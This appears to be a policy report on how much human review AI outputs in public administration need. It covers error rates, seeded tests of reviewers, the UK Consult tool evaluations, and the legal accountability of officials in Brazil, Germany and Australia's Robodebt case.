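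Replacing false citations can easily use up that hour: if each takes 20 minutes, three are enough. Liu and colleagues measured a false-citation rate of 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At that rate, twenty citations would contain 1.3 false ones on average, and replacing them would reduce the saving to about 34 minutes. If the draft framed the question wrongly, she has to start again and has lost time. Drafting specialists in the US House of Representatives have made the same complaint about AI-written bills.

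A lawyer who reads the draft once and signs might need 20 minutes. She saves almost five hours compared with writing the opinion herself, but nearly four of those hours come from skipping the checks. An office that reports large time savings from AI drafts should therefore first find out which of these checks its lawyers still do. It could time a few complete reviews, and also time other lawyers writing opinions on the same files from scratch.

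## How much review each task needs

The full review of a draft opinion in the last example took 250 minutes, which no tax office could spend on each garden. How much checking an output needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anybody could undo it, how often the system errs, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and what the checking costs. A simple formula gives the number of mistakes that get past the reviewers:

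errors that remain = cases × error rate × share not caught

For 1,000 detections in the French pool search, this gives 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.043, or the 26 or so wrong letters estimated earlier.

The formula covers only wrong outputs that reviewers could have stopped. Reviewers also reject some correct outputs, and the system produces no output for the cases it misses. An office has to count these rejections and missed cases separately.

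### Three tasks compared

The first row of this table uses the French figures and assumes that checking a flag takes a minute. The other figures are invented. A bill summary counts as wrong if it omits something that would change the advice, and a draft opinion counts as wrong if its conclusion is wrong.

| Task and type of review | Cases | Error rate | Not caught | Errors that remain | Total time |
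|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool flags: compare outline and photograph (1 minute) | 1,000 | 60% | 4.3% | 26 | 17 hours |
| Bill summaries: follow the links (5 minutes) | 300 | 10% | 90% | 27 | 25 hours |
| Bill summaries: check five points in the bill (20 minutes) | 300 | 10% | 30% | 9 | 100 hours |
| Bill summaries: read the whole bill (3 hours) | 300 | 10% | 10% | 3 | 900 hours |
| Binding opinions: read the draft once (20 minutes) | 40 | 30% | 75% | 9 | 13 hours |
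| Binding opinions: re-examine everything (250 minutes) | 40 | 30% | 10% | 1.2 | 167 hours |

Checking specified points is clearly worthwhile for the pool flags. The officials spend 17 hours and stop 574 wrong letters, which is less than two minutes per letter stopped. If the software improved until only ten flags in 1,000 were wrong, the same work would stop at most ten letters, at 100 minutes each. An owner can answer a mistaken letter in less time than that, so the office could then check a sample and let the other letters go out. It shouldn't do the same with tax bills, because some owners would pay a wrong bill without objecting.

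Checking the five points suggested earlier, such as starting dates and exemptions, in the bill summaries takes 100 hours and removes most of the errors. Reading every bill in full would catch six more errors but take 800 more hours, or about 133 hours per error. That time is worth spending on a bill like the one on rental deposits, where an omission led an agency to refund €4.8 million too early, but not on a bill that renames a form. The ministry could therefore read the important bills in full and check the five points in the others. If it uses some summaries only to decide which department should get a bill, it needs to check only a sample of those.

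Fully re-examining the opinions takes 153 hours more than reading them once and catches about eight more errors, or roughly 20 hours per additional error. That time is well spent on an opinion that binds a whole administration, because it may govern hundreds of later decisions. A routine advisory opinion that follows a template may need only a check that the template still fits the facts and current law.

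Whether a mistake can be undone depends largely on whether anyone notices it in time. An owner who gets a letter about a pool they don't have knows at once that it is wrong. A minister who has never heard of clause 31 can't ask about it, and after the vote it is too late to object. An error in a binding opinion may go unnoticed in a confidential file while other offices copy the opinion. Two tasks with equally serious errors can therefore need very different amounts of review beforehand, if the people affected would notice the error in only one of them.

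All of this depends on knowing the error rate and the share that reviewers catch, and few offices know either.

### Looking for missed cases

In the earlier farm example, the software left 93,300 of 100,000 parcels unflagged, and 200 of those were in breach. The agency has to inspect a large sample of unflagged parcels to find any of the 200.

A parcel picked at random from this group has a chance of 200 in 93,300, or about 0.21%, of being in breach. The chance that a sample of n parcels contains no breach at all is therefore about

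(1 − 0.0021)ⁿ

The agency must inspect about 1,400 parcels to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed breach. At ten visits a day, that would take one inspector 140 working days.

Finding one breach in a sample, or even several, gives only a rough idea of the total. A sample of 1,400 unflagged parcels would contain three breaches on average. If the inspectors found three, the true number among all the unflagged parcels could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 580, which would mean the software detects between 76% and 98% of all breaches. If they found none, the true number could still be as high as about 200.

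The agency is more likely to find missed breaches if it samples parcels where it expects the software to fail. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged parcels are partly under trees, and these contain 150 of the 200 missed breaches. A random sample of about 185 of these tree-covered parcels then has a 95% chance of including at least one missed breach. The agency should report this result separately, since the rate of missed breaches under trees is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. It should also keep a smaller random sample of the other parcels in case the software has a weakness that nobody suspects.

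For legal opinions, an office can ask a second lawyer to research a few questions without seeing the AI draft, then compare the authorities the lawyer found with those in the draft. This is expensive, but a handful of questions may be enough to show that the AI search regularly misses one court or one type of ruling.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

If an office seeds 20 errors among real cases and its reviewers catch 12, the measured catch rate is 60%. But with so few seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from about 36% to 81%. Reviewers could therefore miss from 19 to 64 of every 100 wrong outputs.

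If reviewers caught 120 of 200 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. With only 20 seeded errors, the office can't tell whether a training course has helped, because a rise from 12 caught to 16 could easily be chance. It also can't judge individual reviewers, because 20 errors shared among five people is only four each.

Seeding too many errors also distorts the result. If one flag in a hundred is normally wrong and the office adds errors until one in ten is wrong, reviewers may become more alert than usual, as the luggage-scan experiments suggest. Adding only one error per hundred flags would avoid most of this, but the office would then need 20,000 flags to include 200 added errors, so a small office might take a year or more to get a useful figure.

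Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the ones the system makes. A blue tarpaulin labelled as a swimming pool tests an official's judgment, while a pool outline drawn across a motorway only tests whether she is paying attention. The office also needs to include some outputs known to be correct, and it must remove every test case before it sends any letters. In fairness to staff, it should tell them that the tests take place, but not when.

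### What override rates and review times can show

An override rate is much easier to obtain, because the software can log it. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations and change 20, an override rate of 2%. In one office, the system made 20 errors and the reviewers caught them all. In the other, it made 200 and the reviewers caught 20. The override rate is the same in both offices, although 180 errors remain in the second.

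A second official can distinguish the two offices by examining a random sample of confirmed cases without seeing the system's recommendations. In a sample of 200, she would find no errors at the first office and about 37 at the second. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be poor or the reviewers may distrust a good one. She should therefore examine some of the changed cases too.

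Changes in how often officials change recommendations, and differences between officials, are more informative than the rate itself. If colleagues with the same mix of cases change 5% of recommendations and one official has changed none in 500, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. The reason might still be a target or an instruction from her manager, so it is better to ask her about the figure than to discipline her for it.

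An override rate also can't show what reviewers would have concluded on their own. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025) addressed this with two tests of a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. In a blind comparison, the evaluators compared the tool's results with analysis that people had done separately. In a live pilot, reviewers saw the tool's analysis and could amend it. Agreement in the live pilot may partly reflect anchoring, so an authority that publishes only the agreement rate from a live pilot will probably make its tool look better than it is.

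Review times can show that a review was too short, but not that it was thorough. An official who approves an eighty-page bill summary after nine seconds hasn't compared it with the bill. An official who takes forty minutes may have read every clause, or may have left the file open while doing something else.

### How officials checked Consult

Consult, a tool in the UK government's "Humphrey" suite, also sorts consultation replies into themes. The government's October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours, for £240. Experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. If they had read every response in that time, they would have spent about 1.6 seconds on each.

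According to the Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, human reviewers also analysed a sample of the responses, and an evaluation compared their themes and sentiment readings with the tool's. Policy experts separately read the long submissions that didn't follow the questionnaire, which came from water companies, regulators and campaign groups.

The Commission's description of its method doesn't give the sample size, but an earlier trial allows a rough estimate. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, a page by the government team that built Consult, gives a median of 23 seconds to review one response in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. At that pace, reviewers could check about 3,400 responses in 22 hours, or 7% of the total. The number would be lower if two people reviewed each response and the 22 hours include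 both people's time.

The total of 50,114 responses is also a poor guide to how much there was to read. Campaigns supplied 48,345 of them, and 970 of those followed one template. But the questionnaire had 73 questions, so a single response could contain many separate answers. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 14,756 answers to one open question, on who should set priorities for the water system, in its interim summary.

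Officials can check themes more thoroughly than individual answers. In the Scottish trial, a language model proposed themes for each question, experts corrected them, and the model then assigned the responses to them. A wrongly sorted answer changes a count by one, but a bad theme can distort the count for thousands of answers. The Department for Transport also focused on themes when checking its tool. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* quotes the tool's evaluators as saying they put "scarce human resources" into checking the themes.

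This is a sensible way to find out what most people said. In the question on priorities, 46% of answers favoured the UK and Welsh governments and 31% favoured independent regulators. To account for that gap, the tool would have had to mistakenly move about 1,100 answers from one group to the other. Random errors would largely cancel out, but systematic errors would not, and the Department for Transport found that its own tool was less accurate for some demographic groups.

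The sampling also can't correct for who took part. About 90% of the answers on priorities came from one joint campaign, so the percentages mostly reflect its supporters' views, however well the tool sorted the answers. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that the harder problem is stopping people from gaming consultations, and suggested letting each citizen respond only once.

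### How good the agreement was

The October release compares Consult with two groups of experts. The tool agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool because matching either group counted as agreement.

A fairer figure is how often the tool agreed with each group separately. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, the tool matched both groups or neither where they agreed, and could match only one where they differed. Its average agreement with a single group must therefore have been between about 60% and 69%. That is still higher than 55%, but by much less than the headline figure is.

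The UK government also gives F1 scores, which measure Consult's agreement with each group and the groups' agreement with each other on the same scale. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and gives credit for partial matches when a response has several themes. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, who scored 0.74 against each other. In a larger test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The tool again agreed more closely with the reviewers than they did with one another.

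Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, though, and an earlier test had a less favourable result. DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record, describes a test in which a senior policy adviser's answers counted as correct for 200 responses to each of three questions. The tool chose the same themes as the adviser 62% of the time, and two other human advisers did so 70–73% of the time. The tool took three minutes. The people took about six hours and made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases.

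In the Scottish trial, reviewers changed the tool's themes for 40% of responses, an override rate high enough to show that they were checking the output. According to the Incubator for AI, the changes barely affected the ranking of themes and mostly involved a few themes, which should make such problems quicker to find. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a summary of the same trial, lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements still needed. A missing theme is this tool's equivalent of a missed case, and reviewers won't find it by reading the list of themes.

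A count of themes also won't reveal a single reply pointing out that a proposal conflicts with another law. Officials would have found such a reply in the Scottish consultation because they also read all of the more than 2,000 responses. The UK government's May 2025 press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that officials would soon stop reading every response to major consultations, though they would still review the themes and the sorting on a dashboard. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about whether responses will then be "appropriately read and considered". Officials could partly address those concerns by reading every response that fits no theme and a random sample of the others. Consult's builders are still testing the tool on a small number of consultations and plan a wider launch in 2027.

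### The argument for less case-by-case review

Reviewers can make results worse, although in this report so far more review has meant fewer errors and the only objection has been its cost. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

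On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but in many experiments the AI would have done better still without them.

The average hides two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, in which the AI was equally accurate:

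| Share correct | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In 1,000 cases, adding a human would raise the AI's errors from 270 to 310 with the hotel reviews and cut them from 270 to 100 with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The AI's explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

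An authority therefore needs to find out whether the official or the AI does better alone before it adds a reviewer. Checking a pool outline is probably like the bird pictures, because an official can easily tell a tarpaulin from a pool. Predicting which farmers will cheat may be more like the hotel reviews. When people produced open-ended content, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could be due to chance. Those results were few, and they provide little evidence about how well a lawyer would find mistakes in a finished draft.

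These were mostly laboratory tasks with systems from 2023 or earlier, and the results varied widely. But some later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, published in 2025, most professionals would have earned more by always following the system. The Consult evaluations give a different reason for doubt. Two expert groups agreed on the themes of a response only 55% of the time, so a reviewer who changes the tool's answer may often just be replacing one defensible reading with another.

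In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a legal framework for American agencies that would rely more on testing whole systems. Under his "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and a significant change to the model would require a new procedure. One audit can cover many decisions, so oversight work grows more slowly than the caseload. A 400-hour audit of a system that handles 100,000 cases, for example, takes about 14 seconds per case. But a system that passes an audit with 99% accuracy can still be wrong about a particular farmer.

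### Fairness and the right to be heard

The usual reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. The right to be heard means that people can state their case, and have somebody consider it, before an authority acts against them. A farmer may know that a flood destroyed the crop, or that the agency's own adviser told her to delay mowing. An official can also see that a rule works unjustly in a case its drafters did not foresee. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that full automation may be ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and their averages cover only the kinds of performance researchers chose to measure.

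That is a strong argument for having an official deal with objections, but a weaker one for having an official approve every flag beforehand, because someone who compares an outline with a photograph for a minute hasn't heard anybody. Human involvement doesn't guarantee fairness either. Participants in the Commission's experiment overrode a fair system to choose the kind of candidate they preferred. An authority could therefore spend less time on flags and more on replies.

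In the farm example, officials reviewed every flag, and 1,470 farmers who had followed the rules still got a letter, 294 of whom were wrongly penalised. If the agency instead wrote to everyone the software flagged, without review, 4,900 such farmers would get a letter and, if four in five again cleared themselves, 980 would be wrongly penalised. The agency would also penalise 180 more real breaches that officials had dismissed by mistake.

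If reviewing a flag takes three minutes, dropping the review of all 6,700 would save 335 hours, enough for a call of about seven minutes to each of the 2,780 farmers who hadn't cleared themselves. To get back to 294 wrong penalties, the agency would have to clear 686 of the 980 farmers who had done nothing wrong through these calls. Some would be cleared, since people who ignore a letter may answer the phone. But 3,430 more farmers would first have received a letter suggesting that they had broken the rules. The agency should try the calls on a few hundred cases before it stops reviewing the flags.

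## Who answers when a recommendation is followed

In the farm example, 294 farmers who had followed the rules lost money even after officials had reviewed the flags and farmers had sent in photographs. Each could reasonably ask who is accountable. "Accountable" has at least four meanings, and a different person or body may be accountable in each sense.

### Four kinds of accountability

The most basic kind is explanation, in which somebody tells the farmer which facts and which rule led to the penalty. Blame is a moral judgement, which colleagues, newspapers and parliaments can make without going to court. Personal legal liability means an official pays damages or a fine with her own money. Lastly, the state has a duty to correct the mistake and compensate the farmer, which may apply even if every official behaved well.

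Suppose an official confirmed the false flag after 63 seconds because her manager had given her 400 flags to clear that day. She can explain what she saw on the screen, but perhaps only the supplier knows why the software classified the field as scrub. The CJEU was also concerned about this gap in the SCHUFA case. Much of the blame belongs to the manager who set the quota, and some to the agency if it bought the software without testing it. The official is the most likely to face personal liability because her name is on the decision, but the agency has to repay the money regardless of who was at fault.

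The supplier usually answers to the agency under their contract and owes the farmer nothing directly. When Deloitte repaid part of its fee for the faulty Australian report, the money went to the government. The EU's new rules on defective products will cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a farmer couldn't use them to recover a wrongly refused subsidy.

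### Officials and opinion writers in Brazil

Under Brazilian law, public bodies must compensate people for harm that officials cause in their work, even without proof of fault, as the legal study *Da Legitimidade do Agente Publico para Responder por seus Atos Danosos* explains. The state can then recover the money from an official who acted with intent or fault.

In 2018, Congress gave officials more protection by adding Article 28 to LINDB, the general statute on how to apply Brazilian law. According to TCU (2019), Brazil's federal audit court, the change was partly a response to complaints about an "administrative law of fear", in which officials stopped making decisions because they feared the bodies that audit them. Under the article, public officials answer personally for their decisions or technical opinions in cases of intent or gross error (*Decreto-Lei nº 4.657, de 4 de setembro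 de 1942*, Câmara dos Deputados' consolidated text). The Supreme Court upheld the article in 2024.

A decree of 2019, which the chamber publishes as *Decreto nº 9.830, de 10 de junho de 2019*, sets out what this means in practice:

- A gross error is manifest, evident and inexcusable, and involves a high degree of negligence, recklessness or incompetence.
- It isn't enough that the official's conduct caused the damage. A large loss doesn't prove gross error by itself either.
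- An official who follows a faulty technical opinion is not automatically liable for it. She is liable only if she had enough information to recognise the intent or gross error in it, or if she colluded with its author.
- A superior answers for poor supervision only if the failure to supervise was itself intentional or a gross error.

Despite this protection, the same decree allows an authority to discipline an official for slight carelessness. Nangino's *Erro grosseiro no ressarcimento ao erário* examines the federal audit court's view that Article 28 does not change an official's liability to repay a loss. On that view, an official whose mistake was too small for a fine could still owe the money.

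For legal opinions, the Supreme Court drew a further distinction in 2007. The audit court had held an attorney of the federal roads department responsible for his opinion on a settlement that it later considered irregular. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour and described three kinds of opinion:

| Kind of opinion | When the official needs it | What the official may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | She chooses whether to ask | Decide as freely as before |
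| Mandatory | The law requires her to ask before acting | Go ahead even if the opinion is unfavourable, but ask again if she changes the plan |
| Binding | The law requires her to decide in line with the opinion | Follow it, or not decide at all |

The attorney's opinion was not binding, and the Court held that the author of a purely advisory opinion is not responsible for resulting damage unless he was at fault or made a gross error. In 2019, a panel of the Court added that an opinion writer's responsibility must be proportional to his real power over the decision.

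On that principle, whoever writes a binding opinion should bear more responsibility. Bim (2020), in *A eficácia dos pareceres da consultoria jurídica no órgão de advocacia*, argues that a binding opinion is really a decision, because it leaves the official nothing to decide. He also distinguishes the duty to ask for an opinion from the duty to follow it, which lawyers often confuse. The law may impose the first without the second. At the federal level, an opinion by a ministry's lawyers binds the ministry once the minister has approved it, so the minister shares responsibility for it.

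The law is less settled than these rulings suggest. In 2022, the national bar council asked the Supreme Court to declare that lawyers are not responsible for an opinion unless concrete circumstances connect them to an unlawful purpose. The council's filing, *Proposta de Súmula Vinculante 142*, reports the objections of three justices to rebut them. Justice Alexandre de Moraes said the Court had not yet resolved questions about serious errors and the differences between kinds of opinion, among others.

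### Three lawyers and an AI draft

Suppose three lawyers in a Brazilian agency each receive an AI-drafted opinion that the agency may extend a cleaning contract. Ana and Bruno's draft is wrong because it relies on a rule that Congress has repealed. Ana signs it unread. Bruno opens all twenty sources and confirms that they exist and support the text, but he misses the repeal, which is in a clause of an unrelated law. Carla's draft is correct because her contract is older and the rule still applies to it, but she distrusts the draft and advises against the extension.

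| | Ana signs unread | Bruno misses the repeal | Carla rejects a correct draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | She has no reasons of her own | He can show what he checked | She can give her reasons |
| Blame | Considerable | Slight | Slight, if her reasons were sensible |
| Personal liability | Possible | Unlikely, except perhaps to repay the loss | Unlikely |
| The state's duty | To correct the contract and compensate anyone it harmed | The same | Probably none, though taxpayers pay for an unnecessary tender |

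Ana and Bruno cause the same harm, and a company that lost the chance to bid has the same claim against the state in both cases. The difference in their conduct affects only their personal accountability.

The manager who ordered the extension relied on her lawyers, so under the decree she is liable only if she could have recognised a gross error in their opinion. The repeal was hidden in an unrelated law, so she almost certainly couldn't have. If Ana's superior gave her fifteen drafts to sign that day, Article 22 of LINDB would help her, because it requires anyone judging an official's conduct to consider the practical circumstances that limited it. But it doesn't transfer Ana's liability to her superior, who is liable only for his own gross errors. The state could have to compensate the company without anyone being personally liable.

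Responsibility can also fall on the department that asked for the opinion. Bim writes that government lawyers do not have to verify that the information in the file is true. If the department wrongly stated that the contract allowed an extension, and both the AI draft and the lawyer relied on that statement, the department would be the most accountable for the error.

### Whether signing an unchecked draft is gross error

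Ana was clearly negligent, but under the decree a gross error must also be manifest, so whether she committed one depends partly on what was wrong with the draft.

The case against her is strongest when the cited judgment is invented, because a short search would have shown that it didn't exist. It is nearly as strong when the judgment is real but doesn't support the point it is cited for. TCDF's *Responsabilidade de pareceristas* (2017), a training text from the audit court of Brazil's Federal District, has a separate heading for opinions that contradict the letter of the law or distort a precedent. So auditors knew about the problem before language models made it easier to cause.

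It is harder to blame Ana for the hidden repeal. If Bruno missed it after checking everything, she can argue that she would have missed it too, even if she had read the draft. Her negligence was serious, but it may not have caused the loss. An authority could still discipline her for signing without reading.

A prosecutor could point out that the AGU's guide requires lawyers to review AI output and the risk of invented sources is common knowledge. Ana could reply that her office bought the tool, encouraged her to use it and gave her more documents than anyone could check. The decree also requires proof of the circumstances that made the error gross. A log showing that she had the draft open for nine seconds would provide that proof, but without one, her file looks the same as Bruno's.

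The Supreme Court judgments that the bar council cites date from 2002 to 2019, before government lawyers had such tools, so they don't resolve the question. In the nearest Brazilian parallel, the National Council of Justice began investigating a federal judge in the state of Acre in November 2023 over a ruling that cited non-existent precedents from ChatGPT. He attributed the mistake to a staff member and the heavy workload. Judges have their own disciplinary rules, so even a finding against him would not decide what Article 28 means for an opinion writer.

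### German law and the duty to give reasons

German officials have similar protection. Under Article 34 of Germany's constitution, a person harmed by an official generally claims against the state, which can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence. But the person usually has to prove that an official was at fault. If Bruno worked in Germany and had been as careful as anyone could expect, the company that lost its chance to bid might get nothing, whereas in Brazil it would not need to prove fault.

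German civil service law also lets officials pass responsibility upwards. Federal civil servants are personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and must tell their superior if they doubt that an instruction is lawful. If the superior and the next level up both confirm it, the official must normally carry it out but is no longer responsible. Unlike a software recommendation, a quota of 400 flags a day is an instruction, so an official can object that it makes lawful review impossible. Two managers must then confirm the quota before the official is relieved of responsibility.

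Both countries require authorities to give reasons for their decisions. Under the Brazilian decree, the reasons must cover the facts and the legal grounds and show how the two are connected, but the official may give them by stating agreement with an earlier opinion. If that opinion was an AI draft that Ana signed without reading, the company receives several pages of legal reasoning that no human has examined.

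Those reasons still let the company's lawyer find the repealed rule and challenge the decision, but they don't show whether anyone in the agency thought about it. Caputo makes a related distinction between understanding the reasons for a decision and knowing which official or institution is responsible for it.

### Why following is often safer

At a Brazilian cabinet meeting in April 2020, the environment minister urged his colleagues to simplify regulations while the press was busy with the pandemic. *Pareceres da advocacia pública na conformação e consolidação das escolhas administrativas* (Ramos, 2024) quotes the recording, in which he said that much of this needed only a legal opinion and a signature, but that signing without an opinion meant jail. He valued opinions as protection for the person who signs. Ramos regards binding opinions more favourably, partly because they reduce the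 risk for managers who act in good faith.

The duty to give reasons adds to this effect. Bim notes that federal law lets officials depart from an opinion if they justify doing so, whereas they can agree with one in a single line. The written justification also identifies the official as the person who disagreed.

A rough calculation shows how this can change a decision. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation would cost an official 1 unit of trouble, because others share the blame, and that overriding a correct one would cost her 5. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding is safer for her only if

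p × 1 > (1 − p) × 5

An official protects herself by overriding a recommendation only when the probability that it is wrong is above 83%. If wrongly following and wrongly overriding it would harm the public equally, she should override whenever that probability is above 50%. An official who thinks a recommendation is 70% likely to be wrong therefore protects herself by following it, even though she should override it.

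If many officials act this way, a manager may take the low override rate as evidence that the system is accurate and assign each reviewer more cases.

Civil service careers also reward officials for following recommendations. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, draw on earlier research to describe a "public service bargain". Officials accept limits on their discretion in return for secure jobs and little blame as long as they stay within the rules. An official who follows an approved system can easily feel that she has kept her side of the bargain.

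Stricter liability could make this worse. In the Supreme Court's 2019 case, Justice Luiz Fux warned that lawyers who shared full liability with managers would be less willing to propose new but reasonable interpretations. If an AI tool drafted from earlier opinions, the safest course for these lawyers would be to sign the usual answer. Such liability would have given the AGU lawyers who argued for a wider reading of the innovation law another reason not to do so.

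### The nearest human and the reason to check

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human nearest to an automated system, such as the person who signs off on its recommendation, can absorb the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Designers, managers and software share control over such a system, but courts and the public still look for one responsible individual. The person who last touched the controls is the easiest to find, even if she could do little to change the outcome.

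One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Much of the blame fell on the operators, who had reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. They believed that a relief valve was closed, partly because of a light on the control panel. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, which was stuck open. An official with 63 seconds and one cloudy image is in a similar position, because she has the authority to reject the flag but no means of knowing when she should.

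The usual reply is that nobody has a reason to check if nobody is personally responsible. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies work because penalties influence officials, who care about their jobs, income and freedom. Penalties cannot deter software in this way, because its operator can change or delete whatever makes it respond to them. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" when responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as the responsible party.

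Schmitz and Bryson treat Elish's warning as a requirement for designers and buyers. The person who answers for a system must be able to steer it and verify that it works. That doesn't require understanding the model's internal calculations. If a tool highlights the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can read the documents and see whether the tool is right. The Brazilian lawyers could check their drafts in a similar way if they had the time.

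*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some evidence on how people's sense of responsibility depends on their freedom to choose. It analyses the answers of 274 of the 280 people recruited online. Participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six available for some participants. For others, it blocked the unsafe options until only four, two or one remained. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

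People with only one possible action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. The test statistic H in the table measures how far the four groups' answers differ. The last column converts H into the approximate share of the variation in the ranked answers that the number of options explains.

| What participants rated | H | Variation explained |
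|---|---|---|
| Their own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused it or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
| Having foreseen or understood it | 18.56 | 6% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 3% |

The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the system's responsibility. According to the abstract, they did not differ between the groups, but the detailed results include a small, statistically significant difference between people with one option and people with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. People with one option felt less responsible themselves, but they did not clearly hold the system or the developer more responsible instead.

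The group with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI left them only the correct action. Having two options instead of six did not significantly improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could add a meaningless choice so that users continue to feel responsible. An official has such a choice if the only alternative to confirming a flag is sending it back to a queue that nobody reads. In the experiment, participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

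The participants were members of the public in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, and the researchers measured their feelings after a crash they could not have prevented. The results support the claim that people feel less responsible when they have no real choice. They don't show that people who feel responsible check more carefully. Kupfer and colleagues found that reminders of responsibility did not increase checking, which is evidence against that assumption.

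Elish's argument and the reply to it are compatible if liability depends on control, as in the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling. An authority could penalise officials for skipping checks they had time to make, rather than for being wrong. Ana would then be penalised for signing the draft without reading it, even if it was correct, while Bruno and Carla would not be penalised. If Ana's superior had left her no time to read it, he would be penalised instead. Brazilian law currently holds such a superior liable only for gross error. Lawyers might start producing paperwork to prove they had checked, which Caputo calls "defensive documentation". An authority could limit this by re-examining a few opinions itself instead of asking for longer records.

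### Who answered for Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the next six, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The welfare agency would then demand money back unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

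In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. In 2018, an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in a draft opinion, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General also advised that it was unlawful.

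The state had the duty to compensate. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million after new evidence about what officials had known.

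A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, gave the full explanation in its July 2023 report. Until then, people with false debts had little chance of learning how the scheme came about.

The commission directed most of its criticism at ministers and senior officials rather than the frontline staff who processed the debts, although those staff were the nearest humans in Elish's sense. At least one compliance officer had warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. For years, however, the people who received the debt notices bore the consequences, because they had to disprove the calculation or pay.

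Personal consequences for officials came late and were limited. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could no longer penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided not to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025, more than five years after the scheme ended.
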